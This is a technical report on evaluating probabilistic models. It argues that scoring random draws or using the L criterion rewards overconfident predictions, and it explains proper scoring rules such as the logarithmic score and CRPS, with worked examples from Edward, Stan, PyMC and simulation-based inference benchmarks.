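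The expected loss of draws meets this requirement, because an evaluator can compute it for any box that produces random values. But it fails Gressmann and colleagues' requirement that a score be proper. They argue that no score can be proper if it treats the prediction as a random value. In their framework, the prediction is the distribution itself, which the box must output explicitly.

Their own opening example shows why this matters. The best prediction for a fair die gives each face a probability of one sixth, and forcing the predictor to name a single face would make it "forget" information about the die. Scoring draws from this ideal prediction with squared loss gives an expected loss of 5.83, while always predicting 3.5, a number the die cannot show, gives 2.92.

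The framework also requires test data that are independent of the data used for fitting, which protects against rewarding a model for memorising its training data. This does not fix the problem with scoring random draws, because the loss penalises their spread at every outcome, old or new. The evaluator averages the loss over $M$ test cases, and the typical error of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. More test cases therefore only make the evaluator more certain that always predicting 0.9 scores better than the true distribution.

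Gressmann and colleagues limit their framework to prediction and make no claim about how to judge models whose purpose is to estimate parameters.

### When the draw is what people will use

Scoring draws makes sense if someone will act on a draw. The relevant loss is then that draw's loss, including the part due to randomness.

The Gibbs classifier is a standard example from learning theory. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes it as a collection of simple classifiers, each with a weight. For every new case, it picks one at random according to the weights and gives that one's answer, so it can give different answers to the same case. Its error rate is the expected loss of a random draw, which correctly describes how often its users will get a wrong answer.

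PAC-Bayes theory, which provides guarantees about errors on new data, usually covers random predictors like these. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, point out that many applications cannot use random predictors. A patient seeking a breast cancer diagnosis must receive a consistent answer, and a result that changed from one run to the next would undermine the patient's trust. A hospital would instead use a fixed rule, such as the weighted majority vote of the classifiers.

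The guarantee for the random classifier also limits the vote's error rate. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the weight lies on wrong answers, so a random pick would be wrong at least half the time. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice that of the random classifier. But the vote can also be much more accurate. If slightly less than half of the weight lies on wrong answers in every case, the vote never errs, while the random classifier errs almost half the time. An evaluator who scored the draws would then badly underrate the fixed rule that the hospital would use.

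In image restoration, people may prefer a random draw to the average. Many sharp images can be consistent with one blurred photograph, and averaging them gives a smooth picture that lacks fine detail. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) notes that samples often preserve this detail and tend to do better on measures of how an image looks, while the average does better on squared error. As in the normal example, an image drawn from the true posterior has exactly twice the lowest achievable mean squared error, a fact used in a proof in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024).

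If the restored image is the finished product, the doubled error is real and should count in the evaluation. But it measures how far the image is from the original, not whether the restorer's distribution is accurate. Even when the images must be realistic, a restorer with a less accurate distribution can have a lower error. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) finds that drawing from the true posterior is often not the best method, because another method can reduce the squared error without making the images look less realistic.

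## Do machine-learning tools score models in the way the critics describe?

Gressmann and colleagues state that scoring random draws is common in Bayesian machine learning, but the one source they cite, the paper on the Edward library, does not support this. Edward offers both posterior predictive checks and losses such as squared error, but it keeps the two separate and applies the losses to the mean of the predictive distribution. Scoring random draws does occur elsewhere, mainly in research on simulators and in scattered examples and advice for users of statistical software.

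### How Edward evaluates a model

The library is named after the statistician George Edward Pelham Box. Tran and colleagues built it around a cycle they credit to him, in which the user builds a model, infers its unknown quantities from data, then criticises and revises it. The library includes two kinds of tool for criticising models.

They call the first kind point-based evaluation. It takes the mean of the posterior predictive distribution as the prediction and scores it with a single number, such as the mean squared error or the share of correct labels. Edward's documentation page for *ed.evaluate* describes the same procedure. By default, the function uses 500 posterior samples. It averages random draws to estimate the mean, according to a source code comment that a user quotes in *Ed.evaluate y_pred values*, a thread on Edward's forum: "Monte Carlo estimate the mean of the posterior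 predictive."

Edward averages the draws and then computes the error of that average, which gives the loss of the predictive mean. If it instead computed the error of each draw and then averaged the errors, the result would be the expected loss of the draws. The code would look almost the same, but only the expected loss adds the penalty for spread that makes the score improper.

The second kind of tool is the posterior predictive check. Edward's *ed.ppc* function simulates replicated data sets, 100 by default, and applies a quantity the user chooses to each one and to the real data. It returns the reference distribution and the observed values but doesn't turn them into a loss, and the user decides how to compare them.

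A posterior predictive check (PPC), in the sense of Gelman and colleagues, must compare the real data with replicated data. Point-based evaluation leaves out this comparison, but Tran and colleagues describe it as "a special case of PPCs" in which the user computes the discrepancy on the real data without a reference distribution. They note that a metric such as squared error can serve as the discrepancy. Edward's online tutorial, *Model Criticism*, has the same passage. Someone who read only this passage could conclude that a mean squared error is itself a PPC.

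Tran and colleagues also equate point-based evaluations with scoring rules. This is right for the log-likelihood, one of Edward's metrics, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. It is also right for the squared error of the mean, though that score is not strictly proper.

### Three procedures on one regression

Three different procedures can thus pass under one name. For outcomes $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, let $m_i$ be the mean of the model's prediction for case $i$, and let $Z_i$ be a random draw from that prediction. With squared error, the procedures are:

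1. **The loss of the predictive mean**, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i - y_i)^2$.
2. **The expected loss of draws**, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{E}\left[(Z_i - y_i)^2\right]$.
3. **The loss as a discrepancy.** The analyst computes $D(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - m_i)^2$ on the real data, computes the same quantity on many replicated data sets, and sees where the real value falls among the replicated ones.

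A regression example in the Edward paper shows how much they can differ. Tran and colleagues simulate 500 data points for fitting and another 500 for testing. Each outcome is a weighted sum of five inputs plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has the right form and learns the weights, but its code fixes the noise's standard deviation at 1, ten times too high, so fitting can't correct it.

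The paper reports a mean squared error of 0.0121 on the test data, which is about what the first procedure should give. Perfect weights would still leave an error of 0.01, the variance of the real noise. Averaging 500 draws that each have a variance of 1 adds 1/500, or 0.002, for a total of 0.012. The second procedure would add the full variance of a draw and give about 1.01, so Edward must have scored the mean of the draws.

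The table extends the example to two other values for the assumed noise. Only the 0.0121 comes from the paper. The other figures are this report's own calculations from the example's settings, and they ignore the small errors in the estimated weights.

| Standard deviation the model assumes | Loss of the mean | Expected loss of draws | Discrepancy, real data | Discrepancy, replicated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
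| 1, as in the paper | 0.0121 | 1.01 | 0.012 | 1.00, give or take 0.06 |
| 0.1, the true value | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010, give or take 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The loss of the mean hardly changes from row to row. The small difference in the first row comes from averaging a limited number of noisy draws and would disappear with more of them. Tran and colleagues correctly comment that the error is low relative to the size of the outputs, but the model's 95% prediction intervals would extend about 2 on either side of the prediction, when 0.2 would be enough.

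The expected loss of draws does change when the noise assumption is wrong. It falls from 1.01 to 0.020 when the analyst corrects the assumption, so in this case minimizing it would lead to the better model. But it falls further, to 0.010, when the model assumes far too little noise, so an analyst who kept minimizing it would end up with a badly overconfident model.

Only the third procedure identifies the correct value. Under the paper's model, the real discrepancy is more than fifteen standard deviations below the replicated ones, so the posterior predictive p-value is practically 1. With an assumed noise of 0.01, the real discrepancy is a hundred times the replicated one, and the p-value is practically 0. The analyst can therefore tell that the assumed noise is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

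However, the check needs a suitable test statistic. Tran and colleagues demonstrate posterior predictive checks on this regression with code that uses the largest outcome as the test statistic. The five inputs contribute about 40 to the variance of the outcomes, while the noise contributes 0.01 in reality and 1 under the model. The outcomes therefore have a standard deviation of 6.3 in reality and 6.4 under the model. Their maximum would be much the same either way, so the check would probably have missed a tenfold error in the noise's standard deviation.

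### Where software users do score draws

Edward's users could still follow the second procedure by accident. In the forum thread *Prediction or Criticism of the model mean()*, a user asks why the predicted mean changes every time the program runs. It changes because each request draws new parameters, so a single request for the model's mean gives the mean for one random set of parameters. Requesting many samples at once doesn't help, since they all share that set. To get the posterior predictive mean, one has to make many separate requests and average the predictions. A user who requested one prediction per case and compared it with the outcome would be estimating the expected loss of draws.

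Stan users have deliberately recommended the calculation. In *Bayesian RMSE?*, a thread on Stan's forum, a user wants an uncertainty range for a model's root mean squared error. The first reply suggests comparing each set of posterior predictive draws with the real outcomes, and another also recommends predictive draws. The user tries this and gets values centred on 0.96, although the error of the mean predictions is only 0.658. The user objects that 0.96 doesn't match how well the model seems to predict test data.

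The extra variance of the draws explains the gap. For a model with accurate uncertainty, it doubles the squared error, so the root mean squared error should rise by a factor of about 1.41, from 0.658 to 0.93. The thread ends with a simpler solution, reporting the model's own estimate of the residual standard deviation, which already has a posterior distribution and therefore an uncertainty range. The participants were trying to describe one model's error, and none of them proposed using the draws to choose between models.

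The documentation for ArviZ, a Python library for examining fitted Bayesian models, has a related example. It computes Bayesian $R^2$, which measures how much of the variance in the outcomes a regression explains. The usual formula divides the variance of the predictions by the sum of that variance and the residual variance. The predictions should be the model's expected values, but the example uses posterior predictive draws.

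Suppose a model with accurate uncertainty really explains a share $r$ of the variance. If the function applies the usual formula to draws, the result is

$$R^2_{\text{draws}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2(1 - r)}$$

because the draws vary as much as the outcomes do, and the residuals contain the unexplained variance twice. By this calculation, a model that explains nothing would get 0.33, and a model that explains 90% of the variance would get 0.83. The draws flatter weak models and make strong ones look worse.

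Among the tutorials for PyMC, another Python library for Bayesian modelling, one comes closest to the critics' description. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization for Making Personalized Recommendations* (Salakhutdinov, Mnih and colleagues, 2022) predicts film ratings from 1 to 5, using 100,000 ratings by 943 people. Under the heading "Diagnostics and Posterior Predictive Check", it computes the root mean squared error of the predictions from each posterior sample. Those predictions are random draws, so this is the second procedure, carried out under the disputed name.

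The tutorial, however, plots these errors to check whether the sampling algorithm has converged. Alongside them, it tracks a running error to show how aggregate performance changes with more samples. It makes its predictions by averaging over the samples.

PyMC's main guide to the subject, *Prior and Posterior Predictive Checks*, simulates replicated data sets and plots them against the real data, but does not score draws. To compare the checks with other methods, it quotes the Edward documentation, including the statement that analysts can apply them to model comparison and selection. The quotation brings Edward's description to PyMC users but leaves out the "special case" remark.

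### Distance from the observation in simulator research

The clearest cases come from simulation-based inference, which estimates a simulator's parameters from data. The simulator might model an epidemic or a population of predators and prey. Researchers can run it with given parameters, but they often cannot calculate the likelihood of an observed result. Algorithms therefore use simulated runs to approximate the posterior distribution of the parameters.

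To judge such an algorithm, researchers can draw parameters from its approximate posterior, run the simulator with them, and measure how far each result is from the observation. Some report the median distance as a performance measure. In *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) list three papers from 2019 and 2020 that did so. They discuss the measure under the heading of posterior predictive checks, which they say should be "a mere check rather than a metric".

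The median distance is the expected loss of draws, with a distance in place of squared error and a median in place of the mean. Unlike in the regression example, all the algorithms use the same simulator, so none can lower its score by removing the simulator's own randomness. But an algorithm can still lower its score by understating the uncertainty about the parameters. Lueckmann and colleagues warn that a good point estimate can "game" the median distance even if the estimated posterior is poor.

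A small calculation, also made for this report, shows how. Suppose the simulator adds normal noise with variance 1 to a single parameter, and the prior is very wide. After one observation, the correct posterior is a normal distribution centred on that observation, also with variance 1. Results simulated from this posterior have a variance of 2, one part from the parameter and one from the simulator, and their median distance from the observation is 0.95. An algorithm that ignores all uncertainty and returns only the observed value as its estimate gets a median distance of 0.67, so it scores better than the correct posterior on this measure.

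Lueckmann and colleagues also compared the measure with others in practice. Their benchmark has ten tasks, for which they could obtain samples from the correct posterior. They ran each algorithm with between 1,000 and 100,000 simulations. Their main measure was a classifier two-sample test, which trains a classifier to tell samples of the approximate posterior from samples of the correct one. An accuracy of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, and an accuracy of 1 means that it always tells them apart.

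One of the tasks, Two Moons, has a posterior with two separate crescents. On the classifier test, the algorithms improved with more simulations, and those that chose their simulations adaptively did better than the others at low and medium budgets. The median distance showed neither pattern, so Lueckmann and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, though they kept the results on the project's website.

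Posterior predictive checks are appealing because researchers with real data usually have only the observation, and these checks are the only measure Lueckmann and colleagues considered that needs nothing more. The classifier test requires samples from the correct posterior, which is what the researchers are trying to find, so it can rank algorithms on test problems but can't assess the result of a new study.

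Some later work has followed the benchmark's advice. *Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Simulation-Based Inference* (2024) evaluates a new method on the same ten tasks with the classifier test and another comparison of posterior samples. *Simulation-Based Inference Benchmark for Weak Lensing Cosmology* (2024) also uses the classifier test and cites Lueckmann and colleagues on the test's advantage over posterior predictive checks. Two papers are too few to show that the field has abandoned the median distance.

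### How common is the practice?

Gressmann and colleagues write "occasionally" in their main text and "common usage" in a footnote, and "occasionally" fits these cases better. The three simulator papers reported the distance of draws as a measure of performance. The PyMC tutorial uses the error of draws to diagnose the sampling algorithm, and on the Stan forum it was a suggestion that the user soon questioned. No one appears to have systematically counted how often researchers choose models this way, and private code or unpublished comparisons could contain many more cases.

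Other tools make the distinction explicit. In CausalPy, a package built on PyMC, *PyMCModel.score* compares the observed data with the model's expected value. *Proper posterior prediction scores*, a guide for the R package inlabru, which fits Bayesian models, calculates squared error from the posterior mean. It also warns against adding the predictive variance as a penalty, for the same reason the critics give.

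Recent machine-learning research also uses the term "posterior predictive check" in the statisticians' sense. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) defines a predictive check by a reference distribution, a diagnostic function and a data set to check, and computes a p-value from them. An average loss alone would not qualify, because it has no reference distribution.

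There appears to be no published reply to Gressmann and colleagues, from Edward's developers or anyone else. The lack of a reply is weak evidence either way, because their criticism takes up about a page of a very long paper, which links it to Edward in a footnote.

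## Why did some statisticians choose models by this kind of loss?

The Stan users who suggested scoring draws wanted a quick answer to a practical question, but several statisticians had worked out the same quantity carefully in the 1990s and recommended it for choosing between models. They knew that it adds the predictive variance to the squared error of the mean, and they wanted the variance to act as a penalty for complexity. They were comparing models on the data used to fit them, where a model with more parameters nearly always comes closer to the data.

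### Repeating the experiment in imagination

Suppose a researcher has ten variables that might help predict an outcome. Including or excluding each one in a regression gives 1,024 possible models. A full Bayesian comparison needs a prior probability for every model and a prior distribution for the parameters of each. Two popular shortcuts avoid this work, but they don't use prior knowledge. Both measure fit by minus twice the logarithm of the highest likelihood the model can reach, then add a fixed penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in AIC (Akaike's information criterion) and $\log n$ in BIC (the Bayesian information criterion), where $n$ is the number of observations.

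Laud and Ibrahim's *Predictive Model Selection* (1995) offers a third way. The researcher imagines repeating the whole experiment with the same values of the predictors, and writes $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ for the outcomes that might result. The criterion is the expected squared distance between these replicated outcomes and the real ones:

$$L^2 = \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_i (Z_i - y_i)^2\right] = \sum_i \left(\mathrm{E}[Z_i] - y_i\right)^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(Z_i)$$

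The model with the smallest $L$ is best. Taking the square root puts the criterion in the units of the outcome, which makes it easier to interpret than AIC or BIC.

These $Z_i$ are the same replicated data that a posterior predictive check uses, but $L$ measures only how close they are to the real data. Laud and Ibrahim thought it was clear that a good model's predictions for an identical experiment should be close to what happened.

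The variance term can penalise complexity because the model must estimate every extra coefficient from the same data. Uncertainty about that coefficient makes the predictions more variable, unless the new variable explains enough of the outcome to compensate.

Laud and Ibrahim try the criterion on a well-known data set about cement, predicting the heat each sample gives off as it hardens, in calories per gram, from the percentages of four ingredients. The best model uses three ingredients and has an $L$ of 11.43. A model with only the first two has an $L$ of 11.84. To judge whether the difference of 0.41 matters, they compute a calibration number, the standard deviation that $L$ would have if the data came from the best model. The difference is only about a quarter of this standard deviation, which is 1.74, so they choose the smaller model. Using a single ingredient would raise $L$ to at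 least 36.05, more than 13 standard deviations higher.

The choice looks sensible, and BIC also ranks the two-ingredient model first. But the larger model had the smallest $L$. The authors chose the two-ingredient model by treating the two values of $L$ as equal and applying Occam's razor, so the choice did not come from the penalty in $L$.

### Changing the weight on fit

In 1998, Gelfand and Ghosh put the criterion on a different footing. In their version, which Vehtari and Ojanen explain in their survey, the analyst chooses a point prediction $a_i$ for each case. It should be close to the replicated outcome and also to the observed one, and a number $k$ sets the importance of the second aim. The expected loss for one case is

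$$\mathrm{E}\left[(Z_i - a_i)^2\right] + k\,(y_i - a_i)^2$$

Write $\mu_i$ for the mean of $Z_i$. The best choice is $a_i = (\mu_i + k y_i)/(k+1)$, a compromise between the model's prediction and the observation. Substituting it and adding up the cases gives

$$D_k = \frac{k}{k+1}\sum_i (y_i - \mu_i)^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(Z_i)$$

As $k$ grows, the weight on the first term approaches 1 and $D_k$ approaches $L^2$. At $k = 0$ only the variances remain, so the observed outcomes no longer enter the formula directly. Gelfand and Ghosh reported that their results were not very sensitive to $k$.

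The compromise is an odd prediction because it uses the outcome it is supposed to predict, so nobody could use it for a new case. With $k = 1$ it lies halfway between the model's mean and the observation, and in the limit that gives $L^2$ it equals the observation.

*Model choice* (1999), presented at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics, calls this approach minimum posterior predictive loss. It describes the goal as predicting a replicate well, "tempered by fidelity to the observed values", and applies the method to a large set of residential property sales. It also replaces squared error with a version of logarithmic loss, which gives a penalised measure of likelihood.

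Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha (2001), in *Criterion-Based Methods for Bayesian Model Assessment*, write the weight as $\nu = k/(k+1)$ and call the result the L measure. They extend it to survival studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends, by averaging over the unobserved survival times. They concede that there is "no theoretical justification" for the weight of 1 in the original criterion. For one class of linear models, they show that the true model has the lowest L measure on average if the weight is in an intermediate range, and they use one half in their experiments.

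One of their examples is an AIDS trial with 183 patients, where the outcome is whether the patient died or developed AIDS or a related illness. A model that uses only the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, has an L measure of 16.82. Adding age, treatment and race lowers it to 16.30. As with the cement, the researcher can't tell from the numbers alone whether the gap is large.

Ibrahim and colleagues therefore replace the single calibration number with the distribution of the difference between the two L measures across data sets simulated from the better model and its prior. Simulating these data sets requires a prior whose probabilities add up to one, although part of the appeal of such criteria was that they did not need one.

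### How strong is the penalty?

For normal linear regression, the criterion has a simple formula. Suppose the model has $p$ coefficients, including the intercept, and the noise has the same unknown variance $\sigma^2$ for every case. The standard reference prior, a common choice for analysts who want a prior that adds little information, is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Let RSS be the residual sum of squares, which is the sum of the squared differences between the outcomes and their fitted values.

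With this prior, each $Z_i$ follows a t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. It has $n - p$ degrees of freedom, its centre is the fitted value, and its squared scale is $(1 + h_i)\,\mathrm{RSS}/(n-p)$. The number $h_i$ is larger for cases with unusual predictor values. The variance of a t distribution is its squared scale times $(n-p)/(n-p-2)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z_i) = \frac{\mathrm{RSS}\,(1 + h_i)}{n - p - 2}$$

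The $h_i$ always add up to $p$. Summing the variances and adding the squared errors of the means, which are the RSS itself, gives

$$L^2 = \mathrm{RSS} + \mathrm{RSS}\,\frac{n+p}{n-p-2} = \mathrm{RSS}\,\frac{2n-2}{n-p-2}$$

Since $n$ is the same for every model, the best model has the smallest $\mathrm{RSS}/(n-p-2)$. This is almost the usual estimate of the noise variance, $\mathrm{RSS}/(n-p)$. Minimising that estimate is the same as maximising adjusted $R^2$, which most regression software reports.

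With 50 observations and three coefficients, the divisor is 45. A fourth coefficient lowers it to 44, so adding it improves the criterion if the RSS falls by more than 1/45, or about 2.2%. AIC requires a drop of about 3.9%. Even a useless predictor reduces the RSS a little by chance, and the last column of the table gives the probability that this reduction is large enough for the predictor to enter the model.

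| Criterion | Cut in RSS needed for a fourth coefficient | Chance of accepting a useless predictor |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ criterion | 2.2% | 31% |
| Gelfand and Ghosh, $k = 1$ | 2.9% | 25% |
| Gelfand and Ghosh, $k = 0$ | 4.0% | 17% |
| AIC | 3.9% | 18% |
| BIC | 7.5% | 6% |

The penalty is weak because only the second of the criterion's two terms contains one. The first term is the RSS. The second is roughly $\mathrm{RSS}\,(1 + 2p/n)$ when $n$ is large, with a penalty close to AIC's, so their sum is roughly proportional to $\mathrm{RSS}\,(1 + p/n)$. Vehtari and Ojanen report a matching result from an earlier paper by Ibrahim and Laud, which found that in large samples the penalty is halfway between those of judging a model on its own training data and of cross-validation, which predicts each part of the data from a model fitted to the rest. Lowering $k$ strengthens the penalty by reducing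 the weight of the RSS term.

Laud and Ibrahim knew that the penalty was mild. They calculated that it is always above 1 per coefficient, on the scale where AIC's is 2, and falls towards 1 as the sample grows. They considered 1 enough to favour smaller models, and pointed out that informative priors and the calibration number give further protection. Without these, the chance of accepting any given useless predictor stays near 32% however large the sample is, so a researcher with many such candidates should expect to accept several.

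A proper scoring rule would not necessarily solve this problem, because the weak penalty and the lack of propriety are separate faults. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) applies a proper rule to the same kind of regression with the same prior. In the example above, that rule would require a cut of about 4.4%, a little more than AIC requires. It too has a positive probability of choosing a model that is too large, however much data there is.

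Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, add that the criterion varies a lot from one data set to another, so when a researcher compares many subsets of variables, one may score best by chance. They found the same problem in a cross-validated version, which predicts each outcome from the other data but still adds the predictive variance. Neither version, nor Gelfand and Ghosh's, is an unbiased estimate of how well a model will predict new data.

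### The objection from proper scoring

In a 2005 report, published as a journal article in 2007, Gneiting and Raftery made the more basic objection that the criterion is not proper. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting only the mean of their predictive distribution, as if it were certain.

Changing the weight does not help. If outcomes have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a forecast with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ has an expected penalty of

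$$\nu\left[s^2 + (\mu - m)^2\right] + v$$

For any weight $\nu$ above zero, this is lowest at $\mu = m$ and $v = 0$. At $\nu = 0$, even the mean has no effect, so any forecast with complete certainty ($v = 0$) gets a perfect score.

Part of the criterion's appeal may come from a misreading. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) notes that the criterion looks like the familiar formula that splits expected squared error into squared bias plus variance. But reading it that way assumes that the model's predictive distribution is the true one, which is what the score is supposed to test.

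The repair that Brehmer and Gneiting describe for improper scores would leave only the squared error of the mean. On the data used for fitting, that is the residual sum of squares, and adding a predictor to a least-squares regression never increases it, so the repair would remove the penalty that the criterion was designed to provide.

Squared error also limits what the criterion can detect. Vehtari and Ojanen observe that choosing this loss amounts to treating the location and scale of the predictive distribution as the only features that matter. Skewness and heavy tails have no direct effect. Suppose waiting times average five minutes, with a standard deviation of five. A normal distribution with these values gives negative waiting times a 16% probability and an exponential distribution gives them none, but the criterion scores the two models equally.

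### Do fitted models understate their uncertainty?

A defender of the criterion can reply that the analyst fits the regression by Bayes' rule and does not choose its variance to get a good score. The data determine how much noise the model predicts.

This defence works for the ordinary regressions above. Each model estimates the noise from its own residuals, so its variance term is a multiple of its RSS, and it can lower that term only by fitting better or by using fewer coefficients. Setting $k = 0$ removed the observed outcomes from the formula, but this did no harm in the table because the outcomes still determined the variances.

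The defence fails when the form of a model fixes its variance. In the Poisson example from the Stan guide, the counts had a variance of about 30, while the fitted model allowed a variance of only 5. A negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for the spread, can match both the mean and the variance. If we ignore the small uncertainty about the parameters, the two models compare as follows:

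| Model | Squared error of the mean, per count | Predictive variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Negative binomial | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Both models predict the same mean, but the Poisson model scores better because it understates the noise, even though it had decisively failed the posterior predictive check. Its variance was too low because the Poisson was the wrong distribution for these counts, not because anyone chose the variance to improve the score.

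The gap of 25 would be the same if the analyst had fixed the negative binomial's extra parameter in advance, so it isn't a penalty for that parameter either. It also doesn't depend on $k$, which changes only the first term, and that term is equal for both models. The squared-error version of the method is unsafe for comparing models that make different assumptions about noise. The version based on logarithmic loss would need a separate analysis.

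In their own paper, Laud and Ibrahim used the $L$ criterion to choose the variance itself. The results of an experiment on the strength of welds varied more under some conditions than under others, and they estimated how the variance depended on an experimental factor with two levels. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable, gave an estimate of 0.257 for the factor's effect, which in their model makes the variance at the high level 1.67 times the variance at the low level. The $L$ criterion gave 0.128, a ratio of only 1.29.

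The second ratio is the square root of the first, and this is no accident. Suppose that the two levels have the same number of observations, with residual sums of squares $A$ and $B$, and that the model sets the first variance at $r$ times the second. The data then determine the overall noise level, which is proportional to $A/r + B$. The total of the predictive variances is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{A}{r} + B\right)(r + 1) = A + B + \frac{A}{r} + Br$$

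This is smallest at $r = \sqrt{A/B}$, although the residuals give a ratio of $A/B$. Minimizing the criterion understates the noise in the noisier group and overstates it in the quieter one, because that lowers the total variance.

When Laud and Ibrahim let the variance depend on a second factor, the gap widened. The maximum likelihood estimate of the first factor's variance ratio was about 55, while the estimate from $L$ was about 5. Judging by their calibration numbers, they considered the two sets of estimates essentially equivalent. But someone deciding which welds to trust would draw very different conclusions from each set.

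*Advances in Bayesian Modeling* (2025) still uses the criterion, applying Gelfand and Ghosh's version to Markov chains, which predict the next state of a sequence from the states before it. It compares a chain that has a separate set of probabilities for every pair of previous states with a model that has fewer parameters. The two fit about equally well, and the paper treats the variance term as a measure of complexity that favours the simpler model. That conclusion may be right, but a model can also have a low variance term because it is overconfident. To tell whether it is, the analyst has to compare the predicted variation with the variation in the data.

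## Which scores reward an accurate predictive distribution?

A model cannot improve its expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule by understating its uncertainty. Three widely used strictly proper rules are the logarithmic score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the energy score. They require different outputs from the model and can rank two wrong models differently.

### The logarithmic score

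The logarithmic score is $-\log p(y)$, where lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery point out that using the density $p(y)$ itself as the score, with higher being better, would not be proper. If outcomes follow $N(0, 1)$, the true distribution gives them an average density of 0.28. A uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1 gives them an average of 0.40, even though 92% of them fall outside that range. The uniform distribution's expected logarithmic score is infinite because it gives those outcomes a density of zero.

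The score depends only on the density at the outcome, not on how the model spread the rest of its probability. Gressmann and colleagues note that, apart from changes of scale, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property that works for every kind of outcome.

For a Bayesian model, the predictive density is an average over the posterior distribution. With $m$ posterior draws of the parameters, the estimated score is

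$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(y \mid \theta_i)\right)$$

The likelihood has to be averaged over the posterior draws before the logarithm is taken. Even then, because $-\log$ is convex, the estimate is too high on average when there are few draws. With one draw, it is the score of a randomly sampled parameter value. For the child's coin, when the next flip was heads, this score averaged 1.52, but the correct score was 1.39. With ten draws, the average is about 1.40.

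Some models can simulate outcomes but can't supply a density. The analyst can then smooth the simulated outcomes into a density curve, but this is much less accurate than averaging the densities from parameter draws. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared the methods in 1,000 repeated simulations with a known predictive distribution. Judged by the logarithmic score, averaging the densities from 50 parameter draws typically came closer to the true distribution than smoothing 20,000 simulated outcomes. The analyst can also fit a normal distribution to the simulated outcomes, but unless the predictive distribution is normal, this never converges to the right score, however many draws the analyst takes.

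A forecaster can also exploit densities when the outcomes can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, by placing a very narrow, very tall spike on each one. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting challenge in 2005. Requiring probabilities for the possible values instead of a density removes the problem.

### Repairing the expected loss of draws

The CRPS avoids densities altogether. For any threshold $x$, a predictive distribution gives a probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be at or below $x$. That is a yes-or-no forecast, so the Brier score applies to it. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all thresholds:

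$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The formula also works for rainfall forecasts, which give a positive probability to exactly zero rain and so have no ordinary density.

An equivalent formula shows how the CRPS relates to the flawed score that Gressmann and colleagues criticised. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution, then

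$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P, y) = \mathrm{E}|Z - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}|Z - Z'|$$

The first term of the CRPS is the average absolute error of draws from the predictive distribution. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, to compensate for the distribution's spread. A single predicted value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The CRPS therefore puts point predictions and full distributions on one scale, in the units of the data.

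Suppose the outcome is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. Draws from the correct distribution miss the outcome by 1 on average, and a model that always predicts 1 also misses by 1, so both have the same expected loss. CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the model. That distance is 1 for the correct distribution and 0 for the constant prediction, so their CRPS values are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1, where lower is better.

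With yes-or-no outcomes coded as 1 and 0, half the average distance between two draws is $p(1-p)$. The error rate of draws exceeded the expected Brier score by the same amount in the earlier decomposition, so subtracting $p(1-p)$ from the error rate leaves the expected Brier score.

The next table returns to outcomes from $N(0, 1)$ and gives the expected value of each quantity.

| Prediction | Absolute loss of draws | Half the distance between draws | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
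|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0, 4)$, too wide | 1.784 | 1.128 | 0.656 | 1.74 |
| $N(0, 1)$, the true distribution | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| $N(0, 0.25)$, too narrow | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| Always 0 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 | infinite |
| Always 0.9 | 1.101 | 0 | 1.101 | infinite |

When draws are scored by absolute loss, the true distribution scores worse than even the constant 0.9. With the correction, the true distribution ranks first and the two constants rank last.

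### Estimating the CRPS from draws

The analyst needs only simulated outcomes $Z_1, \ldots, Z_m$ to estimate the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel give an estimate that is correct on average for any number of draws from two upwards:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}|Z_i - y| - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}|Z_i - Z_j|$$

Another common version, which Krüger and colleagues analyse, treats the draws as the whole predictive distribution. It divides the second sum by $2m^2$ because it also counts the distance from each draw to itself, which is always zero. This makes the correction too small by a factor of $(m-1)/m$. With a single draw, the correction is zero and the score is the loss of that draw.

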